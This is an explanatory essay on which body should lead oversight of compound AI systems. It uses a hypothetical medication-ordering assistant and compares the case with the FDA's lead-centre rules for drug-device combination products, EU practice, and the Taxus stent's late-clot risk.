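# Assigning oversight responsibility for AI systems built from several kinds of parts

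## What a compound AI system is, and what overseeing one involves

A compound AI system is made of several interacting parts, such as AI models, search components, hand-written rules and software tools. In a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, for example, one part searches, another writes the answer, and ordinary program code passes text between them. Different companies often build these parts, which makes it hard to decide who should check the finished system.

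The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an article on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The article defines such a system as one with "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". It contrasts this with an AI model, which is only a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. The definition is wide enough to include Google's AlphaCode 2, which used language models to write up to a million candidate programs for one coding problem and then filtered them. Oversight gets harder when the parts are of different kinds, because each kind fails in its own way and needs its own tests.

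*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to the Berkeley article and writes a compound system as *f(L, C, D)*, where *L* is the set of language models, *C* is the set of other components, and *D* is the design that connects them. It makes sense to treat *D* separately, because two companies could buy identical models and components and still build products that behave differently.

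Developers combine parts because it often works better than waiting for a better model. Zaharia and colleagues gave an invented example: a model solves 30% of contest problems, tripling its training budget raises that to 35%, and a system that samples many answers and tests each one reaches 80%. Extra parts can also bring in fresh data, restrict which files a user can see, and filter the model's output. At Databricks, a data company where some of the group worked, 60% of applications built on language models used some form of document retrieval. Zaharia and colleagues also warned that adding a part to a chatbot, such as a content filter, can create unforeseen security risks.

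### The parts, and how far anyone can test them

A hospital might use a medication assistant built from four parts. A language model drafts advice for the doctor, a retriever fetches patient records and drug labels, a rule engine enforces dose limits, and a tool sends the order to a pharmacy. This example is invented but plausible. HLTH (2026) describes an AI agent from the records company Oracle Health that listens to a patient's visit and drafts prescriptions, with likely doses, for the doctor to review.

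**The language model.** A developer trains a large language model (LLM) on huge amounts of text, and the model produces text or actions in response to an input. Chen and colleagues write that LLMs persistently produce fluent but false statements, lack information about anything after their training, and can process only a limited amount of material at once. In medicine, these weaknesses matter most where cases are rare or new. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review from August 2026, reports that language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training.

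Testing an LLM means sampling its behaviour. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six AI products for antibiotic doses in three invented cases of kidney failure. Agreement with the published literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians. Each investigator also gave one product the same questions three times, in fresh browser sessions. At worst, the largest daily dose was eleven times the smallest. The cases were hard, with experts themselves often giving a range, and the products dated from mid-2025, so current models may well do better. But even a model that always gave the same answer to the same words would still need sampling, because there are more possible patients and phrasings than anyone could try. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases produce no error, the tester can say with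 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 0.3%, and only for cases of the same sort.

The **retriever** usually cuts documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If it returns an outdated label or misses the one blood test that matters, the model will write a confident-sounding answer from the wrong material. A tester can write questions for which the right passages are known and count how often the retriever finds them. Because hospital records change by the hour, that score applies only to the collection tested, as it was that day.

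A **rule engine** is software that applies conditions written by people. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a clinical pharmacy team whose rules used criteria such as a blood potassium threshold of 5 mM, an age over 75, or more than 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin three times a day. Pharmacists proposed each rule, and a wider committee that included physicians then had to validate it.

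A tester can check every possible case of a rule like the one for metformin. Suppose the order form accepts doses from 50 to 3,000 mg in steps of 50, taken one to four times a day. That makes 60 × 4 = 240 possible orders. Adding 100 possible ages and ten bands of kidney function brings the total to 240,000, which a computer can still run easily. The tester then knows for certain whether the program does what the written rule requires.

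The written rule may itself be wrong. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases in which medication alerts went off wrongly or failed to go off. A common cause was that the list of routes by which patients take a drug wrongly included some that do not carry it throughout the body, as with some creams. Testing the rule with every possible dose would not expose that mistake. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a law article on harm from flawed clinical software, cites a 2016 analysis that found that such malfunctions were widespread and that existing tests were too weak to catch them before they reached users.

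A correct rule can also have little effect, because many rule engines only warn. In the system that *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes, the ordering software calls the rule engine whenever a doctor submits an order, and the doctor may cancel the order or override the alert. In a trial of alerts for two blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* found that prescribers changed the prescription in 83 of 243 encounters, about a third. The medication assistant's rule engine blocks an order outright, which is a decision about *D*, not the rules.

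In this setting, a **tool** is any software the system can call to look something up or to act. The pharmacy tool acts by sending orders. It might send an order twice after a lost connection, or put the right drug in the wrong field. Engineers can test it with dummy orders against a copy of the pharmacy's system, and they can cover most of the message formats because there are few of them. But the pharmacy could change its own software the following week, and the engineers can't prevent that. A mistake by this tool also affects things outside the system, so someone has to phone the pharmacy before the patient collects the pills.

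**The orchestrating code** controls which part runs when. Zaharia and colleagues describe two options: a programmer writes the sequence in ordinary code, or a model chooses each step as it goes. This may be the most important design choice for oversight. If the sequence is written in code, a reviewer can read it and confirm that every order passes through the rule engine. If the LLM chooses when to call the rule engine, the reviewer must rely on sampling again, and even a thoroughly tested dose limit protects the patient only when the LLM calls the engine.

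### One request and its suppliers

A doctor asks the assistant to renew a patient's metformin. The request goes to the orchestrating code, which belongs to the integrator, the company that assembles the parts. The integrator might be a start-up or the records company itself.

The retriever then looks up the patient's last prescription, 1,000 mg twice a day, and a recent blood test that shows weaker kidney function. The records might be stored in Oracle Health's software, and the drug information might come from First Databank, which sells drug data to hospitals and pharmacies. *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (Pennic, 2026) reports that First Databank now offers a server for AI agents. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

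The code passes all this to an LLM, perhaps OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's, and the LLM drafts a renewal at the old dose. The rule engine then checks the draft. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which publishes the drug database Medi-Span, offers selected developers its drug content and "drug dosing guardrails" through its own MCP server. Suppose the hospital's limit for this level of kidney function is 1,000 mg a day. The rule engine blocks the draft, the LLM writes a new one at 500 mg twice a day, and the doctor approves it.

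Finally, the tool sends the order, perhaps through FDB Vela. Optum, a US health services company, describes Vela as an electronic prescribing network that links prescribers, payers and pharmacies. First Databank would then supply two of the parts. Including the hospital and the pharmacy, seven organisations could have been involved in one routine renewal, and the doctor has probably dealt with two or three of them.

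### How often systems depend on other companies' parts

Nearly all general-purpose AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) depend on outside models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. Only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nearly all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and 20 of the 30 could connect to outside tools through MCP.

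Developers publish little safety evidence about agents built this way. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's public safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. For 25, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. One of their cases is Breeze, the agent builder of the business software company HubSpot. It runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents. Those customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use the agents in ways HubSpot cannot anticipate.

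The index rests on public information up to the end of 2025 and leaves out agents for a single field, so a medication assistant would not appear in it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey of US hospitals that covered software for predicting outcomes such as readmission. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% had some from the vendor of their records system, 52% had some from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves. The shares total far more than 100% because many hospitals use more than one source. The survey did not cover LLMs, and about half of the hospitals replied, but it shows that buying parts from outside suppliers was normal in medicine before AI agents arrived.

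The dependence also extends beyond direct suppliers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, their map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. One chain runs from OpenAI through Microsoft to ByteDance, which accesses OpenAI's models under a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Counting only the supply of goods, services or access, they found 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 within two steps downstream of Anthropic. The search started from 36 large model companies and used mostly English sources, so the map covers that part of the industry best. Links show that relationships exist but not how much anyone relies on them. The map also omits private contracts, so the true network of suppliers is probably denser.

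### Oversight, liability and three questions

Oversight means checking a system, authorising its use, monitoring it and withdrawing permission if necessary. Regulators, hospital committees and the companies that build the product all do this. Liability means having to pay for harm after it happens. Different people can be responsible for each. If the assistant's order injures a patient, a court can spend years on the evidence and divide the damages between the integrator, the hospital and the rule vendor. Permission is harder to divide, because somebody has to give or refuse it before the assistant is used on any patient, with much less evidence. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to test, but it does not make any of them responsible for testing the whole system.

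In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one body accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one would, but each may assume that another has checked the connections between the parts. Shared oversight also raises the question of who leads. Regulators face this question on a larger scale when a product falls under several of them, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does internally with products that mix drugs, devices and biologics.

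Whoever leads must then work out how much of the system's risk comes from its parts and how much from their combination. If an LLM tends to invent doses, every assistant that uses it inherits that risk. Interaction risk, which comes from the combination, is harder to find. Suppose the rule engine has a field named "dose", which its vendor intends for the daily total, but the integrator fills it with the amount in a single pill. The LLM drafts 1,000 mg twice a day, the field contains 1,000, and an order for 2,000 mg a day passes a daily limit of 1,000. The rule vendor's 240,000 test cases all came out right and the pharmacy tool delivered exactly the order it received, so only a test of the assembled assistant would find the fault.

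That bears on whether an authority can approve a part once and let later systems rely on the approval. The EU AI Act already raises this issue in law by setting separate duties for models and for systems, and there is a strong commercial incentive to reuse approvals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*, insurers, retail pharmacies, records vendors and healthcare organisations all use Medi-Span. One thorough review of its dose rules could save each of them from repeating the work. However, they would all inherit any mistake in the review, and the review could not cover how the next integrator fills in the field named "dose".

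## How the FDA chooses a lead reviewer for products that mix drugs, devices and biologics

Three centres inside the FDA review medical products for people. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles drugs, and the Center for Devices and Radiological Health handles devices, from bandages to pacemakers. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles most biologics, which come from living sources and include vaccines and blood products. A combination product contains at least two of these three types, such as a syringe prefilled with a drug. It could fall under more than one centre, so the FDA has to decide which one leads the review.

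### Why it matters which centre leads

*The Office of Combination Products* (Schillinger 2005), a history written at Harvard Law School, describes how the centres work under different laws and require different evidence. The maker of a new drug tests it in animals, asks permission to test it in people, and then applies for approval with results from two human trials. The maker of a biologic must show that it is safe, pure and potent. Device makers often have an easier path, because they can argue that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Between 1976 and 1991, more than 98% of new devices took that path. Only the riskiest devices need full approval, and in 2004 the fee for full approval was about a hundred times the fee for the easier path. A company with a drug-coated implant could therefore face a much longer and more expensive review at one centre than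 at another.

For decades, companies had no reliable way to predict which part of the FDA would review a mixed product. Congress had not foreseen such products when it wrote the main statute in 1938, so the FDA decided case by case. Each decision may have been sensible, but together they did not establish a general rule. In 1990, for example, the FDA moved a hepatitis B test from devices to biologics because blood banks had begun to use it mainly to screen transfusions. It treated a test that finds traces of abused drugs in hair as a device.

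### From the 1990 statute to a dedicated office

In August 1990, Senator Edward Kennedy and four colleagues introduced a bill requiring the FDA to identify a combination product's "primary mode of action" and allow only one route to market. If that action came from a device, neither the product nor any part of it would count as a drug for the purposes of approval. By October, a Senate committee had softened the bill to give one centre "primary jurisdiction" while letting the FDA use any of its staff to make sure the review was adequate. The committee added that companies would still have to provide the same level of safety and effectiveness data on each part. Congress passed the softer version in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, so the lead centre has always been able to use staff from elsewhere in the FDA.

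The Act did not define "primary mode of action". In 1991 the centres partly filled the gap with three agreements, one for each pair. Under the agreement between the drug and device centres, the drug centre led on devices that came filled with a drug and existed mainly to deliver it. The device centre led when the drug helped the device do its job. Under the agreement on drugs and biologics, the drug centre led if the biologic made the drug more effective or less toxic, and the biologics centre led if the drug did the same for the biologic. The agreements were not binding, and they did not cover some new kinds of product that soon appeared.

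In 1997, Congress gave the FDA 60 days to answer a company's request. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company's own recommendation becomes the decision.

Setting a deadline for choosing the lead centre did not make the centres cooperate afterwards. In 2002 the FDA interviewed about 25 of its reviewers. According to Schillinger, they often felt pressed to finish reviews within their own centre rather than spend time consulting another. Some didn't know how to contact the other centres, and nobody could track a product electronically from one centre to the next. When a product failed after reaching the market, it was not always clear which centre was responsible.

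In 2002 Congress ordered the FDA to set up an Office of Combination Products, which opened that December in the commissioner's office. The office assigns each product to a lead centre, tracks consultations between centres and settles disputes about delays, but it does not review products. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products* tells companies to use the lead centre's procedure if they want to appeal against a review decision.

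### The 2005 procedure, step by step

The FDA did not define "primary mode of action" until it published a rule in the Federal Register, *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (2005). The agency said it had checked the vast majority of its earlier assignments against the definition and none would have changed, so the rule mostly formalized existing practice.

A company must first determine whether its product is a combination product. The parts may be joined physically, packed in the same box, or sold separately, each labeled for use with a specific other part. An empty syringe that doctors can fill with any drug does not qualify, so the FDA regulates it as a device. Two drugs or two devices sold together do not qualify either.

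If it is unclear or disputed which centre should lead, the company (the "sponsor") sends the Office of Combination Products a Request for Designation of at most 15 pages. The request describes every known way the product works, identifies the most important one, and recommends a lead centre.

The FDA then classifies each part's mode of action as biological, device or drug. It checks the categories in that order because the legal definition of a drug is so broad that almost any part would fit it. A part counts as biological if it meets the definition of a biological product. Otherwise it counts as a device if it meets the device definition and does not achieve its main purposes through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. Any remaining part counts as a drug.

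The FDA then applies its main test, the product's primary mode of action. This is the mode "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects". "Therapeutic" here includes diagnosing or preventing disease. The FDA looks at what the whole product is for, what each part is meant to do, how long each part's contribution lasts, and any data that compare the parts.

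The FDA must be able to answer with "reasonable certainty", which it explained as meaning that knowledgeable experts do not doubt the answer, given the data available when the FDA makes the assignment. Companies usually ask for an assignment early in development, when there may be little data, so the FDA cannot meet this standard for some products.

For those products the FDA has two fallback criteria, which it applies in order:

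1. **Similar products.** The FDA picks the centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. The comparison is between whole products, so experience with each part separately is not enough.
2. **Relevant expertise.** If no centre has such experience, the FDA picks the one with the most expertise in the new product's most significant questions of safety and effectiveness.

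Under these criteria, the FDA said it might consider, for example, whether the device has a new or complex design, whether the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose of the drug is small, whether it has already approved one of the parts, and which part poses the greater risk. One commenter suspected that the FDA meant to decide mainly by relative risk. The FDA replied that risk was one factor and not always the main one.

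The 60-day default applies throughout. It exists to stop a product from waiting indefinitely while the centres argue, and it does not depend on which centre is best qualified.

### Three of the FDA's own examples

A drug-releasing stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open and slowly releases a drug to stop new tissue from blocking it again. The FDA reasoned that the product works mainly by holding the artery open, and that the drug improves on what an uncoated stent would do. So the device centre leads, without any need for the fallback criteria. The FDA did not base this decision on which part was more likely to hurt the patient, although drug-coated stents later raised fears of late blood clots.

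A surgeon implants a disc where a tumour was, and the disc releases chemotherapy there over a long period. Like the coated stent, the disc is an implant that releases a drug. But the drug centre leads its review, because the chemotherapy prevents the tumour from returning and the disc is there to hold and release the drug.

These two cases are easy because one part plainly serves the other. When that is less obvious, data about each part alone can help. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device blocks a tumour's blood supply and carries a coating of chemotherapy. The FDA supposed that the device alone worked much better than the drug alone, so it gave the lead to the device centre. It added that the answer might change with a different drug or disease.

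One contact lens both corrects the patient's vision and releases a drug for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The patient could wear ordinary lenses and use eye drops instead, so neither action depends on the other. The FDA could not determine which action contributes more, so it turned to the fallback criteria. The device centre had experience with lenses and the drug centre with glaucoma drugs, but neither had reviewed a product that did both, which ruled out the similar-products criterion. Under the expertise criterion, the FDA judged that the lens raised fairly routine questions, while the drug raised harder ones about its manufacture and its performance in patients, so it chose the drug centre to lead.

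The FDA then imagined a later applicant with an identical lens. It would assign that lens to the drug centre under the similar-products criterion, because the centre now has a precedent. One close decision can therefore determine which centre reviews a whole line of similar products.

The expertise criterion can also favour the device centre. The FDA described a spinal implant that supports broken vertebrae in cancer patients and releases a painkiller. The hardest questions concerned the implant's strength and wear, so the device centre would lead and consult the drug centre about the painkiller.

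### What the assignment leaves open

Assigning a stent that contains a drug to the device centre does not decide what its maker must prove about the drug. One commenter on the 2005 rule wanted the primary mode of action to determine the legal requirements as well. The FDA refused, stating that the primary mode of action determines "assignment only". The lead centre may accept one application for the whole product, or the FDA may require separate ones. The regulation, eCFR's *Designated agency component*, still allowed both in June 2026, with its wording unchanged since 2005.

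In practice, the choice of lead reviewer is closely linked to the type of application a company files. The FDA tells companies that one application is generally enough, and that its type typically follows the part with the primary mode of action. If that part is a drug, the company usually files a drug application. Companies therefore care a lot about the assignment, even though it formally settles little.

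A company may also need evidence that only the supplier of a part has. The supplier can put confidential data in a "master file" at the FDA and write a letter that lets the company rely on it. Reviewers can then read the data without the company seeing it. A similar arrangement could help AI integrators, who often need to show how a model was tested when its developer won't publish the details.

### Changes since 2005

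The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 put the FDA's definition of primary mode of action into statute. Shapiro and Karst (2016), in *Cures Act Changes Regarding the Regulation of Combination Products (Section 3038)*, explain that Congress also barred the FDA from treating a product as drug-led or biologic-led solely because it has some chemical action in the body. A company that disagrees with an assignment can demand the scientific reasons for it and can agree with the FDA on studies of how much the chemical action matters. Shapiro and Karst call such studies another costly burden but think the expense may be worthwhile for a product that would not survive a wrong assignment to the drug centre.

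When a company builds an already approved part into a new product, the Act also lets the FDA ask only for the data it needs to approve the new product. This includes data on any "incremental risks and benefits" of the combination, and the FDA takes into account its earlier findings about the part. For instance, if an approved drug goes into a new pump, the company should not have to prove the drug's basic effectiveness again, but it would still have to show that the pump delivers the drug safely. This is a limited form of component-level certification, since approval of the part shortens the later review but does not replace it.

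Reusing an approval can create other problems. If a device-led product relies on another company's approved drug, its maker must deal with that company's patents, and a lawsuit can delay approval by up to 30 months. Shapiro and Karst also point out that the Act does not help when the device and drug are sold separately and the drug's label has to change. The drug company may refuse to cooperate, and some products have stalled for that reason.

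In 2018 the FDA proposed new rules for assigning products. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, objected that the rules departed from what Congress had written in the Act about chemical action, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA's Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018).

*Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA*, a 2021 federal appeals court case, concerned the earlier step of classifying a product. Genus sold barium sulfate, a liquid that patients swallow so that their organs show up on X-rays. The FDA regulated all such contrast agents as drugs, and it argued that it could choose either category when a product met the definitions of both a drug and a device. The court held that a product meeting the narrower device definition must be regulated as a device, unless it is a combination product. Congress responded in 2022 by classifying contrast agents as drugs again. The case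 did not change the test for combination products, but that test starts by classifying each part, so a change in the categories can affect the result.

The FDA has kept adding guidance. In 2025 it finished a guide to preparing a "Pre-Request for Designation", an informal way to ask for its opinion (Al-Faruque, 2025, *OCP director*). Its Office of Combination Products was also working on the status of software that patients use with a drug or biologic, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the fiscal year ending in September 2024.

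### How often the FDA uses the procedure

Few companies need a formal decision, apparently because most can tell from earlier products which centre will lead on theirs. The FDA received 645 original applications for combination products in the 2024 fiscal year, including requests to begin human trials. According to Al-Faruque, the drug centre led on 433, the biologics centre on 138 and the device centre on 74. In the same year the agency received only 48 formal requests for designation. It found 34 of them incomplete, and companies withdrew another five. Including two requests left over from the year before, it made 11 decisions, and only five of those concerned products that turned out to be combinations.

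The office made all 11 decisions on time, taking an average of 59 of the permitted 60 days. It also completed 39 informal assessments, 74% of them within a 60-day target that carries no penalty for lateness. FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) found a similar contrast in the previous year's figures and concluded that deadlines with consequences work. That seems right, but the office has some control over when the 60 days begin, because a request it considers incomplete does not count as filed.

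FDA Law Blog attributes some of those incomplete requests to the 15-page limit and recommends abolishing it. The limit probably does make it harder to write a complete request, but it can't be the whole explanation. Informal requests have no page limit, and the office still found 36 of 82 of them too incomplete to assess in 2024.

The blog also criticizes the office for sending too many products to the drug centre. In the 2023 fiscal year, the office provisionally assigned 23 of 31 combination products there, though most of the companies probably wanted to be regulated as device makers. But these figures cover only products whose assignment was unclear and whose makers chose to ask, and they don't show how many of the 23 were wrongly assigned. Courts have sometimes sided with companies, and a district court twice overturned the FDA's decision to treat Diphoterine, a skin wash made by Prevor,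 as a drug.

Choosing the lead centre is also a small part of the work. The centres consulted one another 1,162 times about combination products in 2024, and 704 of those consultations were requests from the drug centre to the device centre. Some concerned products already on the market, so dividing the total by the number of applications would not give an accurate rate per application. Still, consultation is clearly routine now, which it wasn't for the reviewers interviewed in 2002.

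### The European rule for devices that contain a medicine

The EU also starts from what each part does. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a device that contains a medicine is still regulated as a device if the medicine only assists it. If the medicine has the main action and the two form a single product, medicines law applies instead.

A drug-coated stent would count as a device. A "notified body" is in charge, which is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has authorised to check devices. The notified body must ask a medicines authority for an opinion on the drug's quality and safety, including the benefits and risks of putting it in the device. The authority has 210 days to reply once it has all the documents. If the opinion is unfavourable, the notified body cannot issue the certificate.

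The EU rule gives the consulted body more power than it has in the United States. The FDA's regulation lets the lead centre choose whether to consult another, while the EU rule makes consultation compulsory and lets the medicines authority block the product. This makes the EU process slower and involves more organisations. At a conference in Baltimore, European regulators and companies discussed how to streamline it, according to RAPS's *Regulators, industry experts look to streamline EU combination product oversight*.

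### Does the method need one person in charge?

All three FDA centres answer to the same commissioner, who can settle disputes between them. Many AI systems fall under several agencies with no shared boss below the president or prime minister, so the FDA's method might not work for them.

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divides oversight of genetically engineered organisms and the products made from them among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture. The White House decided that existing laws were sufficient. It wanted a single agency to handle each use of a product where possible, and a lead agency to coordinate the reviews where several agencies were needed.

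Each agency kept its own laws, which limits what a lead agency can do. For a maize plant engineered to produce its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could harm other plants, the EPA reviews the insecticide, and the FDA reviews the maize as food. A lead agency can organise the timetable and share documents, but it cannot grant a permission that only another agency can legally give.

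Deciding which agency is responsible for a product can take years, as it did for engineered mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec developed male mosquitoes whose offspring die young, and later a version in which only the female offspring do. The FDA spent several years reviewing the earlier version under its powers over animal drugs. In 2017 it announced that the EPA would regulate as pesticides any mosquitoes meant to reduce the mosquito population, while the FDA would keep those meant to prevent disease in people or animals. This division depended on intended use, much as the FDA's own test does. But Oxitec had no 60-day default to rely on, and it had to continue with a different regulator.

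The objection is partly right. Separate agencies can divide up products and cooperate for decades, but "lead agency" means much less without a common superior or a law that binds them all. A common superior isn't enough, either. In 2002, 12 years after Congress told the FDA to choose lead centres, reviewers skipped consultations even though they all worked for one commissioner. Three things helped: an office with the power to assign products, a deadline, and a way to track consultations. A legislature could create those for several agencies, but it would also have to decide whether the lead agency may overrule the others.

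### The procedure applied to the medication assistant

A regulator could apply the reasoning behind the FDA's test to the four-part assistant described earlier, but not the test itself. The test sorts drugs, devices and biologics, and joining software parts together does not by itself make them a combination product. Suppose the regulator has one team for AI models, one for clinical rules and data, and one for ordering systems, and must decide which should lead.

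The regulator would start with the assistant's intended effect, which the integrator says is to help doctors prescribe suitable drugs at suitable doses with less work.

The regulator could then compare the four parts as the FDA did with the tumour-blocking device, by asking how much each achieves without the others. Without the LLM, the doctor has an ordinary ordering system with dose limits, which many hospitals already own. Without the tool, the doctor can still read the draft and enter it by hand. The LLM therefore seems to contribute most, so the AI model team would lead.

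The most dangerous part of a system may be one that contributes little to its purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the LLM proposes a harmful dose in one of every 200 drafts, and that the rule engine and the doctor together catch 95% of those. In 100,000 orders, 25 of the 500 harmful drafts would reach the pharmacy. Suppose also that the tool duplicates or misdirects one order in 2,000 after the doctor has approved it. That would produce 50 faulty orders that only the pharmacy could catch. The tool contributes least to the assistant's purpose, but it would send the pharmacy twice as many errors as the LLM.

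The FDA's method addresses this through consultation. The lead reviewer has to judge whether the product's benefits justify its risks, which is easier for someone who understands the part that provides most of the benefit. Specialists can examine the rest. For the assistant, though, optional consultation looks too weak. A team that mostly samples LLM outputs might not realise that a lost connection can cause a prescription to be sent twice. The EU's approach would be safer because the AI model team would have to consult the ordering team and could not approve the assistant over that team's objection.

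The result also depends on how the integrator describes the product. If it sells the assistant as a safety check that catches bad prescriptions, the rule engine might contribute most, and the clinical rules team would lead. The FDA accepts this kind of variation and has said that one product with two purposes could go to two different centres. But descriptions of software are easy to rewrite, so a regulator would need to check that hospitals use the assistant as the integrator describes.

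If experts could not agree on the main contribution, the regulator would move to the fallback criteria. The ordering team may have reviewed many electronic prescribing systems, but none in which an LLM wrote the prescription. That experience probably would not count, because the regulator has to compare whole products. The expertise criterion would then bring risk into the decision. It might still favour the AI model team, because engineers know how to test the tool, as they do the contact lens, while the LLM is new and harder to understand. The balance would change if the integrator let the assistant send prescriptions without a doctor's approval, because the most significant question would then be what the system is allowed to do by itself.

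A regulator of AI systems would need to be more careful with the 60-day default. At the FDA it rarely takes effect, because the office meets its deadlines and handles only dozens of requests a year. An AI regulator could receive far more. If it fell behind, integrators would choose their own reviewers, and some would choose the one they expected to be most lenient. A safer default would send late cases to a fixed team, or to whichever team has the power to stop the product from acting.

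Reusing approvals would also be harder. An approved drug has a fixed composition and its maker needs permission for important changes, whereas an LLM's developer may update it while keeping the same name. A regulator could borrow the "incremental risks" approach only if the approval specified an exact version and the integrator had to report any replacement. The LLM also resembles the empty syringe because its developer sells it for use with almost anything, so the developer's tests cannot cover every product built around it.

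Choosing a lead team would help most with the dose-field fault from the earlier example, in which the integrator enters the amount in one pill where the rule engine expects the daily total. Three teams that each examined only their own part could all approve the assistant. A lead team would be responsible for the whole product, including how the parts connect. To find the fault, it would still have to require a test of the assembled system, and the FDA's assignment procedure leaves that decision for later.

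## New risks in combined medical products: the Taxus stent and the Infuse bone graft

The FDA's assignment procedure determines which centre leads a review, and that centre decides how much evidence to demand. The device centre led the reviews of two products that later harmed patients. The Taxus stent combined a metal stent with a well-known cancer drug, and some patients developed blood clots that doctors had not linked to either part. The Infuse bone graft combined a metal cage for the spine with a new protein, and much of the harm seems to have come from the protein itself.

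### Late blood clots in the Taxus stent

After doctors put a bare metal stent in a heart artery, the cells of the artery's inner layer often multiply and block it again within weeks or months. Boston Scientific coated its Taxus stent with paclitaxel, a drug that stops cells from dividing, and the FDA approved the product in 2004. A rival stent, Cordis's Cypher, released the drug sirolimus. Both kept arteries open better than bare stents did, but some patients developed clots inside the drug-releasing stents months or years later.

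The effect that kept the arteries open probably also caused the clots. According to *Targeted Delivery of Bioactive Molecules for Vascular Intervention and Tissue Engineering*, the drugs hold back both the muscle cells that would block the stent and the cells that form the artery's lining. The artery heals more slowly, which may leave bare metal or coating in contact with the blood. Inflammation may add to the danger. In computer simulations, paclitaxel took 20 times longer than sirolimus to detach from tissue, so it could build up in the artery wall. The plastic coating that carried the drug was also permanent.

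Doctors had little reason to expect this. In *Emergent Regulatory Systems and Their Challenges*, the legal scholar and doctor George Horvath (2019) found no mention of clots in arteries on paclitaxel's label and no relevant reports in the medical literature apart from those on stents. Doctors had not associated bare stents with late clots either. However, Horvath cites one study that put the risk of very late clots in bare stents at 0.1%, so the drug may have multiplied a tiny existing risk rather than created a new one.

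The main trial behind the approval of Taxus also missed the problem. The clots were rare, and many came late. *Everolimus-Eluting versus Paclitaxel-Eluting Stents in Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Alazzoni, Al-Saleh and Jolly, 2012) pooled four randomised trials, with 6,792 patients, that compared paclitaxel stents with newer ones that release a different drug, everolimus. Clots formed in 2.3% of patients with paclitaxel stents and 0.7% of those with everolimus stents. For clots more than a year after the operation, the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%.

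At those rates, a trial with 500 patients in each group would expect four very late clots in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 2,200 patients in each group and follow-up well past the first year. Even that follow-up might be too short. In *Incredibly late thromboses in first generation drug eluting stents*, Shaik, Mohammed and colleagues (2009) described three patients whose clots formed more than 50 months after they received a stent. They concluded that the risk might never end and that patients might need two anti-clotting drugs indefinitely.

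The risk to any one patient was small, but the clots could be fatal. *Stent Thrombosis and Restenosis with Contemporary Drug-Eluting Stents*, a 2023 review, cites an analysis in which 14% of patients with a late or very late clot died within a year. Combined with the 0.8% figure, that suggests roughly one death per thousand patients from very late clots, though the two numbers come from different groups of patients. Deaths from heart disease were 1.6% with paclitaxel and 1.2% with everolimus, but the trials that Alazzoni and colleagues pooled were too small to show whether the choice of stent affected them.

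Manufacturers kept the drug-coated stent and improved its design. The 2023 review credits newer stents, better surgical technique and better anti-clotting treatment with a large fall in clots. One later analysis, *Factors associated with early, late, and very late stent thrombosis among patients*, linked drug-coated stents to about a third of the risk of clots seen with uncoated stents between one month and one year, after adjusting for differences between patients. The stents were not assigned at random, and the result does not cover clots after the first year. Adding a drug to a stent evidently doesn't have to make late clots common, because the risk depended on which drug the maker used and how the stent released it.

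### Inherited risk and interaction risk

A patient who is allergic to the metal in a bare stent will probably react the same way to a drug-coated stent made of the same metal. A reviewer can learn about this inherited risk from the bare stent's record. The late clots were an interaction risk. They arose because the drug slowed healing around metal that stayed in the artery.

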